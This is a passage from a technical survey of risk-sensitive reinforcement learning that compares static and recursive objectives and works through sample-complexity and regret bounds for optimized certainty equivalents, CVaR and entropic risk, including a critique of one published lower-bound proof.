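samples, where L is the steepest slope of u over the possible range. With L = 1, this is the optimal risk-neutral rate when every step has its own transition probabilities. For mean-variance with c = ½, L is about H, so the bound grows like H⁶. The known upper bound for the recursive version, in discounted problems, grows like H⁸.

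The best action can change abruptly when the budget crosses a threshold, which complicates the proof because an error bound at one budget doesn't automatically carry over to nearby budgets. Chávez and Li replace the optimal policy with a slightly random one that changes smoothly with the budget and is almost as good. Covering all the budgets then adds only a logarithmic factor.

Their method also covers risk measures with more than one free parameter, such as EVaR, whose formula maximises over both β and η.

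### Wrapping an optimistic learner

Without a simulator, the agent has to explore. Wang and colleagues take an existing risk-neutral algorithm and run it in the budget-augmented MDP. Their first method uses an optimistic algorithm, which supplies an estimate V̂(s₁, b) that is not below the true optimal value, apart from a small allowed error. In each episode:

1. The algorithm computes V̂(s₁, b) for all starting budgets.
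2. The agent picks the budget b̂ that maximises b + V̂(s₁, b).
3. It plays one episode from that budget and passes the data back to the algorithm.

The regret bound follows from two inequalities. Optimism implies that the best static OCE is at most b̂ + V̂(s₁, b̂). The agent's OCE is at least b̂ plus the true value of its policy from that budget, because the OCE is a maximum over splits. Subtracting the second bound from the first cancels b̂ and leaves the regret of the risk-neutral algorithm. Wang and colleagues state that regret for rewards of size 1, so the result must be multiplied by the largest value of |u|.

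They scale the total reward to lie between 0 and 1, so this factor is 1 for the mean, 1/τ for CVaR, 1 + c for mean-variance and (exp(β) − 1)/β for entropic risk. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, the factor for regret in the original units is |u(−H)|, which also appears in the recursive bounds.

The guarantee depends on the risk-neutral algorithm and the class of MDP:

- In an MDP with S states and A actions, the algorithm UCB-VI gives a regret of about |u(−H)| · √(SAHK) over K episodes, plus a term that doesn't grow with K except through logarithms. It pools its counts over all steps, so the transition probabilities must not change during the episode.
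- In a low-rank MDP, the number of states can be infinite, but the transition probabilities depend on only d unknown features. The algorithm Rep-UCB gives a total shortfall proportional to H³Ad²√K on the scaled rewards. This is a bound on the policies it proposes. It isn't strictly a regret bound, because the agent also takes random actions to collect data.
- In an exogenous block MDP, a small part of the hidden state responds to the agent's actions and an arbitrarily large part, such as traffic in the background of a camera image, doesn't. The algorithm GOLF has a regret that grows with the size of the small part only. It requires a finite set of possible totals and a class of value functions that is closed under the Bellman update, and it is too slow to run in practice. The bound was the first for risk-sensitive learning in this class.

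For CVaR, the factor 1/τ in the first of these bounds can be reduced to 1/√τ, as the section on CVaR explains.

If we ignore constants and logarithms, then for 100 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and c = ½, the static bound drops below the trivial limit KH after about 4 million episodes, while the bound for recursive mean-variance does so only after about 78 billion. The recursive analysis allows transition probabilities to differ at every step, but this explains only a small part of the gap.

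The main reason is that the slope of u enters only once. In the chain of 20 coin tosses, recursive mean-variance gives full weight to the last state, even though the agent reaches it only once in a million episodes. Under the static version, the imagined opponent can multiply the probability of any episode by at most 1 + H, or about 22, so the state still has almost no weight and the agent can do well without learning what to do there.

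Choosing b̂ exactly is difficult because of the multiple peaks, so Wang and colleagues round the rewards to a grid with spacing of about 1/K and try every grid point. The total rounding error over K episodes is then at most of order H.

### Policy gradients with a budget

The second method gradually adjusts a policy's parameters to raise its average utility. The policy takes the state and the remaining budget as inputs. Gradient methods like this don't explore on their own, so training has to start from a range of budgets. Wang and colleagues assume that the total reward can take only finitely many values and draw the starting budget uniformly from them. For example, an episode of ten steps, each with a reward of 0 or 1, has 11 possible totals.

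Because training improves the average over all starting budgets, the error at the one that matters can be larger than the average by a factor equal to their number, M. The total shortfall over K updates is at most

M · (largest |u| × shortfall of the risk-neutral method + 2 × sum of the value-estimation errors).

Suppose the natural policy gradient uses exact values and a separate parameter for every combination of state, budget and action. Its risk-neutral shortfall, summed over K updates, then stays of order H however large K is, so the average shortfall per update falls like 1/K. With neural networks and estimated values, the bound also includes approximation and sampling errors, which add up over the updates.

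There is also a guarantee for each update. The quantity max over b of { b + value of the current policy from b } is a lower bound on the policy's OCE, up to estimation error, and no update can lower it by more than M times the estimation error. The OCE itself may still fall. Earlier guarantees for risk-sensitive policy gradients covered only local optima or the limit of infinite training.

Wang and colleagues tested both methods on the two-step example, with UCB-VI and the natural policy gradient. The table gives averages over ten runs with 95% confidence intervals. Here the total reward ranges up to 2.5 and isn't rescaled.

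| Objective | Best policy without memory | Optimistic method | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at τ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.71 ± 0.08 |
| CVaR at τ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.12 ± 0.03 | 1.12 ± 0.03 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.95 | 1.07 ± 0.01 | 1.06 ± 0.01 |
| Mean minus twice the variance | 0.5 | 0.81 ± 0.01 | 0.75 ± 0.08 |
| Entropic risk at β = 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 ± 0.01 | 1.23 ± 0.03 |
| Entropic risk at β = 2 | 0.91 | 0.90 ± 0.02 | 0.90 ± 0.01 |

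As expected, memory makes no difference for entropic risk. In the two mean-variance rows, the figures without memory, 0.95 and 0.5, come from the plain mean-variance formula. That formula doesn't match the OCE here because a total of 2.5 is too far above the mean. The OCE, with its flattened utility, gives 1.04 and 0.75, so memory still helps, but by much less than in the table.

In a further test, neural networks trained with three different gradient methods all reached the optimal CVaR of 0.75. They levelled off at a policy without memory after about 2,000 steps and found the better one after about 8,000. Training was less stable and often diverged when the policy network received the budget as a plain number, so each possible budget was given its own input. The example has only one real decision, so it proves that memory can be necessary but is weak evidence of how the methods perform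 on large problems.

### OCEs as safety constraints

An agent may also have to keep a risk below a limit while it pursues another goal, such as a robot that should move fast without exceeding a safe speed. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, allow an OCE in the objective, in the constraints, or in both. They apply it neither to the total reward nor to the value of the next state, but to the reward of a single step, chosen at random with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ for step t. The objective is the largest value over policies and η of

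E[ Σ γᵗ (η + u(rₜ − η)) ].

For a fixed η, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a modified reward, so the agent needs no budget. The paper argues that the criterion is more sensitive than a discounted total to very low rewards far in the future. However, it ignores how rewards at different steps are related. Suppose one policy alternates between rewards of 1 and 0, while another tosses a coin at the start and then earns either 1 at every step or 0 at every step. When γ is close to 1, about half of the discount weight falls on rewards of 0 under each policy, averaged over the coin toss. The criterion therefore rates the two almost equally, even though the first policy's total is certain and the second's is either zero or the maximum possible.

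Lee and colleagues handle constraints with Lagrangian duality. Each constraint gets a multiplier λ, and the agent's reward rises or falls by λ times the margin by which the agent meets or misses the constraint. An ordinary learning algorithm can then search for the best policy with the multipliers fixed. This solves the original problem only if finding the best policy first and the worst multipliers second gives the same value as the reverse order.

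For fixed splits η, the problem is a standard constrained one with modified rewards. Santiago Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that the order of maximisation and minimisation doesn't matter for such problems, provided some policy strictly satisfies every constraint. Lee and colleagues apply this result for each choice of splits, then maximise over the splits. Their method is exact if the same condition holds throughout a region around the best splits. In practice the user doesn't know that region, and without the condition the method gives only an approximation. Whether exact duality holds without the condition is an open question.

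The algorithm alternates between training a policy with a standard method, PPO, and adjusting the prices and splits by small gradient steps. It provably approaches a point where small changes to the splits no longer help, though this may not be the best solution. With noisy gradients, the bound on the number of rounds grows like 1/ε⁸, and each round requires a nearly optimal policy for the current prices.

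The experiments use simulated robots from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, with random noise added to their actions. The agent maximises its average reward under a CVaR constraint at level 0.3. In four navigation tasks, the comparison is with PPO without any constraint:

| Task | Violations, PPO | Violations, constrained | Reward, PPO | Reward, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
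| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The constrained agent avoided all violations in the last ten evaluation episodes, though in the Button task it lost almost 90% of the reward. These tasks don't test the value of risk aversion, because a risk-neutral constraint would have been equivalent. The constraint variable is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the limit is 0, so constraining either the CVaR or the mean requires violations to have probability zero.

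The speed tasks are more informative because speed varies continuously. In these tasks, the learned split settled at the speed the robot exceeded 30% of the time, as the theory predicts for CVaR. This took millions of training steps (5 to 18 million across all the experiments) and careful tuning of the step sizes.

### Static or recursive?

The two objectives represent different preferences, and neither approximates the other. An agent that is optimal under one can perform badly under the other.

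The static objective is the natural choice when only the total matters, as with the final value of an investment. It is also easy to interpret, for example as the average total reward in the worst 5% of episodes, whereas the recursive value doesn't correspond to any simple statistic of the outcomes.

The recursive value also depends on how the designer divides time into steps. In the helicopter example, the recursive CVaR is 0 only because the control failure and the crash are separate steps. If the model treated the whole flight as one step, the recursive CVaR would equal the static CVaR of 0.8, even though the danger to the helicopter would be the same.

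The main argument for the recursive objective is that the agent never has a reason to abandon its plan. A static plan can require behaviour that looks reckless when the time comes, such as gambling after a bad start because the sure option would miss the target anyway. This may be acceptable for a program that will carry out its policy unchanged, but it is harder to defend if someone can reconsider halfway, such as a patient deciding whether to continue a treatment, or if a bad intermediate state is harmful in itself.

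Recursive objectives also offer some protection against a wrong model. Chávez and Li note that these objectives are closely related to robust MDPs, in which an adversary can change the transition probabilities separately for every state and action. A designer who distrusts the model at every step may want this caution, even though it makes the agent too pessimistic if the model is right.

In online problems with long horizons, the static objective is easier to learn, at least for mean-variance and CVaR, although the agent has to track a budget and find the right starting value for it. The objective is easier to learn because it gives little weight to states the agent rarely reaches. In some applications those states matter most, so ease of learning alone may be a poor reason to choose it.

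## Conditional value-at-risk: how the sample cost grows with the tail level

CVaR at level τ depends only on the worst τ fraction of outcomes. Halving τ halves the number of observations that fall into that tail, which suggests that the agent needs twice as much data. The general OCE bounds suggest four times as much, because they contain the square of the utility's range, which is proportional to 1/τ for CVaR. Researchers have published bounds of both kinds.

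### Two calculations for one decision

Take a single reward X between 0 and H. For a fixed split η, the learner has to average u(X − η), which is −1/τ times the shortfall, the amount by which X falls below η. The shortfall lies between 0 and H, so the terms range from −H/τ to 0. Hoeffding's inequality uses only this range. Up to constants and a logarithm, it ensures an error of at most ε after

H² / (τ²ε²)

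draws. Halving τ quadruples this number.

The variance leads to a smaller one. The best η is the τ-quantile of X, and at most a τ fraction of outcomes lies below it. The shortfall is therefore zero with probability at least 1 − τ and never exceeds H, so for τ up to 1/2 its variance is at most τ(1 − τ)H². Dividing by τ² gives a variance of at most (1 − τ)H²/τ for the terms in the average, so the leading cost is about

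H² / (τε²).

With τ = 0.05 and H = 1, the variance argument gives a sample size of about 19/ε², and the range argument gives 400/ε². For an error of 0.1, these are 1,900 and 40,000 draws. Bernstein's inequality, which uses both the variance and the range, makes the variance-based figure a guarantee by adding a term of order H/(τε). This term is smaller than H²/(τε²) when ε < H.

The table shows why the 0.98/0.02 lottery is consistent with this, even though estimating its CVaR takes 1/τ² times as many draws as estimating its mean. Dividing each entry by ε² gives a number of draws for rewards between 0 and 1.

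| τ | The lottery | The hardest payoff for this τ | Range argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 3.1 | 11.5 | 156 |
| 0.04 | 12.3 | 24 | 625 |
| 0.02 | 49 | 49 | 2,500 |

For the lottery, halving τ quadruples the number of samples needed, because the chance of a zero stays at 0.02 while its effect on the CVaR doubles. But the hardest payoff to estimate changes with τ. If a zero is clearly more likely than τ, it fills the whole tail, and a small error in its probability doesn't change the CVaR. The hardest payoff therefore has a bad outcome with probability about τ, so the lottery is the hardest only at τ = 0.02. As τ falls, the hardest payoff's bad outcome becomes rarer and its variance smaller.

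In *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) use this kind of payoff to show that no method can succeed with substantially fewer samples than the variance argument gives. At τ = 0.05, lowering the probability of a zero payoff from 0.05 to 0.045 raises the CVaR from 0 to 0.1. A learner needs roughly 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.005² = 1,900 draws to tell these two probabilities apart, the same number as before. For one decision, halving τ therefore doubles the number of draws needed.

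### Bandit margins based on the variance

For a bandit with A arms and K rounds, the same pair of payoffs leads to a regret of at least order √(AK/τ). Multiplying this bound by a factor c multiplies the number of rounds needed to reach a given average regret by c². Halving τ raises the bound by a factor of √2, so it doubles the number of rounds needed.

Wang, Kallus and Sun match this rate with an optimistic algorithm, Bernstein-UCB. For rewards between 0 and 1, it adds the margin

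(1/τ) · (√(2τℓ/n) + ℓ/n)

to the estimated CVaR of an arm with n draws, where ℓ is log(AK/δ). The τ under the square root is the bound on the variance of the shortfall. In the earlier example with a safe arm and the lottery, the general OCE margin needed about 11,800 draws to fall to the gap of 0.25. With the same logarithm, this margin needs about 2,900.

The second term of the margin matters when rewards are discrete. An earlier algorithm, Brown-UCB, left it out. That algorithm had the right rate for continuous rewards, but its margin can be too small when individual outcomes have positive probability.

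### Static CVaR: the same answer in the long run

Under the static objective, some of the hardest MDPs are effectively large bandit problems. Wang, Kallus and Sun use a tree in which the actions lead to one of many final states and only the last step gives a reward, so each path through the tree acts as an arm. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, any algorithm's regret over K episodes is at least of order √(SAK/τ) on some MDP of this kind.

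Their algorithm for MDPs, CVaR-UCBVI, tracks a budget b, as the static objective requires. For every state and budget, it estimates the smallest achievable average shortfall and subtracts a bonus, so the estimate V̂ is never too high. It then starts the episode with the budget b̂ that maximises b − V̂(s₁, b)/τ.

The size of the bonus determines how fast the regret grows. A bonus based on the range gives a regret of about √(SAHK)/τ. A Bernstein bonus uses the estimated variance of the next state's value. The variances of the H steps add up to the variance of the final shortfall, which is at most 1, so the regret falls to about √(SAK)/τ. An earlier bound by Osbert Bastani and colleagues was larger by a factor of S√H, or about 316 for 100 states and 10 steps.

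To match the lower bound, the proof also has to show that the variance of the final shortfall is about τ. This is true if b̂ is close to the τ-quantile of the total reward. Wang, Kallus and Sun ensure this by assuming that under every policy the total reward has a probability density above some positive minimum. The assumption excludes any problem with finitely many possible totals, including the problems they use to prove their own lower bound. Without an assumption like this, a learner can't reliably find a quantile. If a fair coin pays 0 or 1, the sample median of any odd number of tosses is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

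Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, removes the assumption without changing the algorithm. The proof compares b̂ with a budget of 0, where the expression b − V̂/τ equals 0 because rewards are never negative and there is no shortfall. Since b̂ maximises this expression, b̂ − V̂/τ is at least 0, so V̂ is at most τb̂ and hence at most τ. The true average shortfall is then at most τ plus the estimation error. The shortfall lies between 0 and 1, so its square is never larger than the shortfall itself, and its variance is at most its average. The variance is therefore also at most τ plus the estimation error, whether or not the learner finds the quantile.

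Up to constants and logarithms, the resulting regret bound is

√(SAK/τ) + (SAHK^(1/4) + S²AH)/τ.

The first term matches the lower bound and grows fastest with K. The other terms still contain 1/τ and can be larger than the first until K is very large. With 100 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and τ = 0.05, the first term becomes the largest only after about a trillion episodes, even ignoring constants. Chen accordingly claims optimality only for large K.

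The same argument improves the CVaR bound for Wang and colleagues' reduction, which runs a risk-neutral algorithm with a budget. They had already lowered the bound's factor of 1/τ to 1/√τ for algorithms whose regret shrinks with the variance of the outcome, but again assumed a minimum density. Chen shows that this assumption is unnecessary if the algorithm's value estimates are never too low. The proof relies on the form of CVaR's utility and doesn't extend to every OCE.

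Rounding the rewards to a grid with spacing g lets the agent search all the budgets, but can add as much as KHg/τ to the regret. Wang, Kallus and Sun suggest a spacing of 1/√K, which makes that term H√K/τ. It then grows as fast as the leading term in K and faster in 1/τ. In the example above, rounding would add 200√K to a leading term of 100√K. A spacing of 1/K adds only H/τ = 200 in total, but the computing time then grows like K³ instead of K².

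### Recursive CVaR with a simulator

Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, analyse value iteration for recursive CVaR on a model estimated from simulator samples. With H = 1/(1 − γ), they state that learning a policy takes at most about

SA · H⁴ / (τ²ε²)

samples, and that on some MDPs every algorithm needs at least about

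SA · (1 − γτ) · H⁴ / (τε²).

The upper bound is lower than the general OCE bound by a factor of H². Deng and colleagues avoid the loss from acting on slightly wrong values by comparing the learned policy's true value directly with its value in the estimated model. Their proof applies Hoeffding's inequality as though the learned policy's values were independent of the sample, but they depend on it. A standard technique from risk-neutral theory should repair this step without changing the rate.

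For a fixed τ below 1, both bounds grow like H⁴, compared with H³ for a risk-neutral agent. An example shows where the extra factor of H comes from. Suppose an agent uses CVaR at τ = 0.05 with γ = 0.9, and an action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever unless the action fails. If failure leads to a state with no reward forever, lowering the chance of failure from 0.05 to 0.049 raises the action's value from 0 to 0.18. If the agent instead has to try again after a failure, the same change raises the value from 0 to 1.53. The imagined opponent makes nearly every attempt fail, so the agent tries many times, and an error in the failure probability affects every attempt.

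If τ is at least γ, the problem is nearly risk-neutral, and Deng and colleagues give matching bounds of order SA · H³/ε². The condition τ ≥ γ becomes stricter as the horizon grows, from τ ≥ 0.9 when H = 10 to τ ≥ 0.99 when H = 100.

The upper and lower bounds have the same 1/τ gap between them as the range and variance arguments for one decision. Deng and colleagues tried Bernstein's inequality and found no improvement when τ is below γ. But their proof loses the advantage of looking only at the tail, because it replaces the variance of the shortfall with the variance of the next state's full value, which can be as large as H²/4 for any τ.

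Keeping the smaller variance gives a better bound for value learning. As in the proof for general OCEs, it is enough to estimate the CVaR of the optimal values, which don't depend on the sample. With N samples per state–action pair, each CVaR estimate has an error of about H/√(τN), and the horizon multiplies this by at most H. The total cost is then about

SA · H⁴ / (τε²).

Turning value estimates into a policy adds another factor of H², for a total of at most about SA · H⁶/(τε²) samples. This bound is smaller than Deng and colleagues' when τ is below about 1/H². The upper bounds given here for value estimation and policy learning come from a short derivation using known steps and are not published theorems. Deng and colleagues leave closing the gap to future work.

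### A lower bound of 1/τ² and its proof

Mortensen and Talebi reach the opposite conclusion. They state that learning a policy for recursive CVaR requires at least about

SA · H² / (τ²ε²)

samples, and describe 1/τ² as the correct dependence on τ. The table compares the bounds at γ = 0.9. Each entry is the factor that multiplies SA/ε², without constants and logarithms.

| Bound | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.001 |
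|---|---|---|
| Lower bound of Deng and colleagues, policy learning | 191,000 | 10 million |
| Lower bound of Mortensen and Talebi, as stated | 40,000 | 100 million |
| The same lower bound with a corrected proof | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Upper bound from the variance argument, value learning | 200,000 | 10 million |
| Upper bound of Deng and colleagues, policy learning | 4 million | 10 billion |

At τ = 0.05, the lower bound of Deng and colleagues is larger than the newer one. As stated, the newer bound becomes larger once τ falls below 1/H², which is 0.01 here. But Mortensen and Talebi state the same 1/τ² rate for value learning, where it conflicts with the variance argument. At τ = 0.001, the claimed minimum for value learning is ten times the number of samples that suffice. This ratio keeps growing as τ falls, so constant factors can't explain the difference.

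The conflict is even more direct on the MDPs in the proof. Each state–action pair there has a single random transition, so estimating its value is the same as the one-decision problem, which takes about H²/(τε²) samples.

The proof makes the error described earlier. It gives the bad state a probability of (1 − τ)/2, although its argument requires at most τ. This probability meets the requirement only if τ is at least 1/3, where 1/τ² is at most three times 1/τ. The bound therefore can't show which rate applies as τ shrinks.

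With a probability of τ/2 instead, the lower bound becomes about

SA · H² / (2τε²).

It holds for ε up to about H/40, a range that doesn't shrink with τ. The original rate also fails for very small ε, because the variance argument applies there too.

All the lower bounds with a valid proof therefore grow like 1/τ. Together with the upper bounds from the variance argument, they imply that halving a small τ roughly doubles the number of samples needed for each task when everything else stays fixed. For policy learning, the joint dependence on τ and the horizon H is still an open question. The best upper bound is the smaller of H⁴/τ² and H⁶/τ, and the lower bound is about H⁴/τ.

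### Recursive CVaR online

For online learning, Du and colleagues use an optimistic algorithm, ICVaR-RM, with a bonus of (H/τ)√(L/n) for an action tried n times, where L is a logarithm. Up to logarithms, its regret over K episodes is at most

F · (HS/τ) · √(HAK),

where F is the smaller of two numbers. One is τ^(−(H−1)/2), which comes from the imagined opponent multiplying probabilities by up to 1/τ at every step. The other is 1/√w, where w is the smallest positive probability with which any policy visits any state at a given step.

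In the worst case, the bound grows like τ^(−(H+1)/2). The lower bound of Du and colleagues, which uses a chain of unlikely transitions, grows like τ^(−(H−1)/2). The lower bound of Xu and colleagues for recursive OCEs grows only like τ^(−1/2) for CVaR. For five steps, these rates are τ^(−3), τ^(−2) and τ^(−1/2), respectively.

| Bound on regret | Factor at τ = 0.05 | Effect of halving τ on the number of episodes |
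|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, Du and colleagues | 8,000 | 64 times as many |
| Lower bound, Du and colleagues | 400 | 16 times as many |
| Lower bound, Xu and colleagues | 4.5 | twice as many |

The last column refers to the number of episodes needed for a given average regret. For some MDPs, halving τ multiplies this number by at least 2^(H−1), compared with a two- or fourfold increase for a single decision.

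The exponential growth requires states that are very hard to reach. In the earlier helicopter example, the rarest state is a crash, with probability 0.01, so 1/√w is 10. If we treat this as a three-step problem, lowering τ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises τ^(−(H−1)/2) from 20 to 1,000, but F stays at 10. The bonus still makes the rest of the bound grow like 1/τ. Du and colleagues report that the visitation factor also appears in their lower bound, so it reflects a real difficulty of the problem.

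The upper and lower regret bounds of Du and colleagues still differ by a factor of 1/τ. Their bonus depends on the range of the shortfall, and they considered Bernstein bonuses suitable only for averages. The results for static CVaR show that Bernstein bonuses can also work for a tail risk. It is an open question how much of the gap these bonuses could close in the recursive problem, because the online proof also has to control the CVaR of estimated values that depend on the same data.

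## Entropic risk: a cost exponential in the horizon

For entropic risk without discounting, the static and recursive objectives coincide, so the objective is easy to interpret and also has a Bellman equation. However, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows exponentially with βH, the risk parameter times the horizon, even with a simulator. The exponent was uncertain until 2026 because the best upper bounds contained exp(2βH) and the lower bounds only exp(βH).

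### Why the Bellman equation survives

An exponential turns a sum of rewards into a product. Let Z be the average of exp(−β × reward still to come). The entropic value is −(1/β) log Z, so a smaller Z is better. An immediate reward r multiplies Z by exp(−βr), so the best attainable Z at step h satisfies

Z_h(s) = the smallest value over actions a of exp(−β r(s, a)) · E[Z_{h+1}(s′)],

with Z = 1 after the last step. This is the exponential Bellman equation. Like the risk-neutral one, it contains a plain average over the next state.

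The earlier two-step episode shows why the agent needs no memory. At β = 1, the sure reward of 0.5 gives Z = exp(−0.5) = 0.607. The gamble, which pays 1.5 with probability 0.75 and otherwise 0, is better because it gives a lower Z of 0.417. If the agent has already received a reward of 1, both numbers are multiplied by exp(−1), so the gamble is still better. The random first reward contributes a factor of 0.684, so at the start Z = 0.684 × 0.417 = 0.285, and the value is 1.25.

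The recursive objective takes a logarithm after every step, but the exponential at the step before cancels it, so the result is the same as applying the entropic risk once to the total return. In *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, Essakine and Vernade (2026) cite a 2023 result by Alexandre Marthe and colleagues that entropic criteria are essentially the only utility-based criteria with this consistency over time.

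### What discounting changes

With a discount factor, the logarithm and the exponential no longer cancel. The entropic risk of γX at parameter β equals γ times the entropic risk of X at parameter γβ. The static objective multiplies a reward t steps from now by γᵗ, so the agent treats risks at that step as if its parameter were γᵗβ, while the recursive agent uses β at every step.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and β = 1, and in ten steps the agent will choose between a sure reward of 4 and a gamble that gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing. The recursive agent values the gamble at 2.3 and takes the sure 4. The static agent applies a parameter of 0.35, values the gamble at 5.9 and plans to take it. If it started over at the choice, it would use β = 1 and prefer the sure 4. The static plan is therefore time-inconsistent, and the policy has to depend on how many steps have passed,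 though still not on the rewards already collected.

The sample bounds for discounted problems below are all for the recursive objective.

### Why a one-in-22,000 disaster matters

Suppose the total reward is H, except that with probability p it is 0. Then

Z = p + (1 − p) exp(−βH).

At β = 1 and H = 10, exp(−βH) is about 0.000045, or one in 22,000. If p has this same value, the disaster contributes as much to Z as all the successes combined. It doubles Z and lowers the value by (log 2)/β, from 10 to 9.31, while the mean falls by only 0.00045.

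A sample of 22,000 draws has a 0.37 probability of missing this disaster, in which case the agent estimates the value at 10. The agent needs about 550,000 draws, containing about 25 disasters, to reduce the typical error to 0.1. A single draw is enough to estimate the mean that accurately.

### Two lower bounds

Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, a study first posted in 2025, build their hard MDPs around this example. The MDPs have the same form as those behind the general OCE lower bound, where a single random transition leads to a state that pays 1 forever or to one that pays nothing. If the good state has probability q and there is no immediate reward, the value of a state–action pair is

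−(γ/β) log(q exp(−βH) + 1 − q), where H = 1/(1 − γ).

The proof compares a failure probability of exp(−βH) with a slightly smaller one. At β = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.02, the two probabilities are 4.5 and 3.7 in 100,000, and the values are 8.38 and 8.46. No estimate is within 0.02 of both values, so the learner has to find out which probability is true. In 700,000 draws it would see about 32 failures in the first case and 26 in the second, a difference of one standard deviation.

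With far fewer draws, the samples from the two MDPs look so similar that an algorithm that is usually right on one is too often wrong on the other. Up to constants, value learning needs at least

SA · γ² (exp(βH) − 3) / (β²ε²) · log(SA/δ)

samples when ε is below about γ/(40β). Policy learning has nearly the same bound, with log(S/δ) in place of log(SA/δ).

The bound is negative, and so uninformative, when βH is below log 3 (about 1.1), as with β = 0.1 and H = 10. This is partly due to a rounding step in the proof, but the construction also stops working in this range. As β tends to zero, the failure probability exp(−βH) tends to 1, and a probability near 1 is as easy to estimate as one near 0.

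Essakine and Vernade avoid this by halving the failure probability. For small β it then tends to 1/2, the hardest case for a risk-neutral learner, and their bound turns into the known risk-neutral one. (They use a negative β for risk aversion, so their formulas appear here with the sign reversed.)

Their setting is online. In each episode the agent first decides how long to wait, then walks through a tree of states to a leaf and picks an action there. One combination of waiting time, leaf and action has a slightly lower chance of failure than the rest, and there are about SAH combinations to test. For small ε, the number of episodes the agent needs is at least of order

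SAH · exp(βG) / (β²ε²) · log(1/δ)

when βG is large. G is the maximal achievable reward, the largest total that can occur in one episode if every transition goes well. The extra factor H, compared with the simulator bound, appears because each step has its own transition probabilities.

In these MDPs, G is less than 2H/3, because the agent earns nothing while it waits and walks through the tree. The theorem therefore doesn't establish an exp(βH) dependence on the horizon. If the tree is shallow, limiting the wait to a step or two brings G close to H, but it also removes the factor H from the bound.

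### How the online bounds fell

Yingjie Fei and colleagues proved the first finite-time regret bounds for entropic risk in 2020. Essakine and Vernade report that these bounds grew like exp(3βH²). With H = 10, this factor is about 10¹³ even at β = 0.1.

The square of H came from the analysis. Recovering the value from an estimated average of exp(−βV) requires a logarithm, which is so steep near exp(−βH) that it can enlarge the estimation error by a factor of exp(βH). If the proof converts back to values at every step, these factors multiply over H steps. The general regret bound for recursive OCEs is similarly weak because its product of slopes grows like exp(βH²/2) for entropic risk.

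In 2021 Fei and colleagues removed the extra factor with the exponential Bellman equation. Their algorithm does all its calculations with Z and adds the exploration bonuses there too, so errors pass through averages instead of logarithms. The bonuses shrink as the agent gathers more visits, and also towards the end of the episode, where less reward is at stake. The regret over K episodes became about

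(exp(βH) − 1)/β · HS√(AK).

In 2023, Xiaoyan Hu and Ho-fung Leung lowered this by a factor of √S, which is 10 for 100 states. In 2024, Liang and Luo matched the 2021 rate with a different method, estimating the whole distribution of the return.

All these bounds still contain exp(βH), which becomes exp(2βH) in the number of episodes needed for a given average regret. The simulator bound of Mortensen and Talebi contained the same factor. Their algorithm is the plug-in method already described for general OCEs, and for value learning its first guarantee was

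2γ² · SA · H² (exp(βH) − 1)² / (β²ε²) · log(2SA/δ).

At β = 1 and H = 10, exp(2βH) is about 485 million, and the lower bound's exp(βH) is about 22,000.

### Range and variance for one step

The extra factor already appears when the learner estimates the entropic risk of a single payoff X between 0 and H. Let Y = exp(−βX), which lies between m = exp(−βH) and 1, and let μ be its mean. The plug-in estimate is −(1/β) log of the sample mean of Y. For small errors,

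error in the value ≈ (1/β) × (error in the sample mean) / μ.

So the accuracy of the risk estimate depends on the relative error of the sample mean. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of Y and bounds the error by about (1 − m)/√n. The mean μ could be as small as m, so a proof that divides by m bounds the relative error by about (exp(βH) − 1)/√n. Making this bound smaller than βε takes about exp(2βH)/(β²ε²) draws.

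This combines two worst cases that can't occur together. If μ equals m, then X always equals H, and Y doesn't vary at all. The Bhatia–Davis inequality makes this precise. The product (1 − Y)(Y − m) is never negative, and taking its average gives

Var(Y) ≤ (1 − μ)(μ − m).

Divided by μ², the right-hand side is largest at μ = 2m/(1 + m), so

Var(Y)/μ² ≤ (exp(βH) − 1)² / (4 exp(βH)) < exp(βH)/4.

Only about exp(βH)/(4β²ε²) draws are therefore needed. At β = 1 and H = 10, the ratio is at most 5,506, whereas the squared range divided by m² is 485 million.

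As with CVaR, Bernstein's inequality turns this into a guarantee. Its additional term requires about exp(βH)/(βε) draws, so it also contains the exponential only once.

The inequality holds with equality when the payoff is 0 with probability 1/(1 + exp(βH)) and H otherwise. The payoff of 0 is almost the same disaster as in the lower bounds. The imagined opponent raises its probability to exactly one half, so a small relative error in the probability has a large effect on the value. The agent would see a much more common disaster often enough, and a much rarer one would hardly affect Z.

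The 0.98/0.02 lottery at β = 10 also has βH = 10, but its bad outcome is about 440 times as likely as in the hardest case. The ratio Var(Y)/μ² is 49, so reducing the typical error to 0.02 takes about 1,200 draws, compared with about 138,000 in the hardest case.

### Closing the gap for online episodes

Essakine and Vernade published a matching upper bound for online episodes in May 2026. Their problem, best policy identification, is policy learning without a simulator: the agent explores for as long as it needs, then stops and returns a policy, and only that policy counts. Their algorithm, Entropic-BPI, repeats four steps:

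1. It works backwards from the last step and computes an optimistic (low) and a pessimistic (high) estimate of Z for every state, using the observed frequencies.
2. It picks the policy that looks best under the optimistic estimates.
3. It computes a certificate, an upper bound on how far this policy's Z can be above the smallest attainable one.
4. It stops if the certificate is small enough. Otherwise it plays one episode with the policy and updates the frequencies.

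The main part of the bonuses that separate the two estimates depends on the estimated variance of the next state's Z and shrinks like 1/√n after n visits. A second part depends on the range and shrinks like 1/n. The factor S appears only in the second part, so it does not enter the leading term of the final bound.

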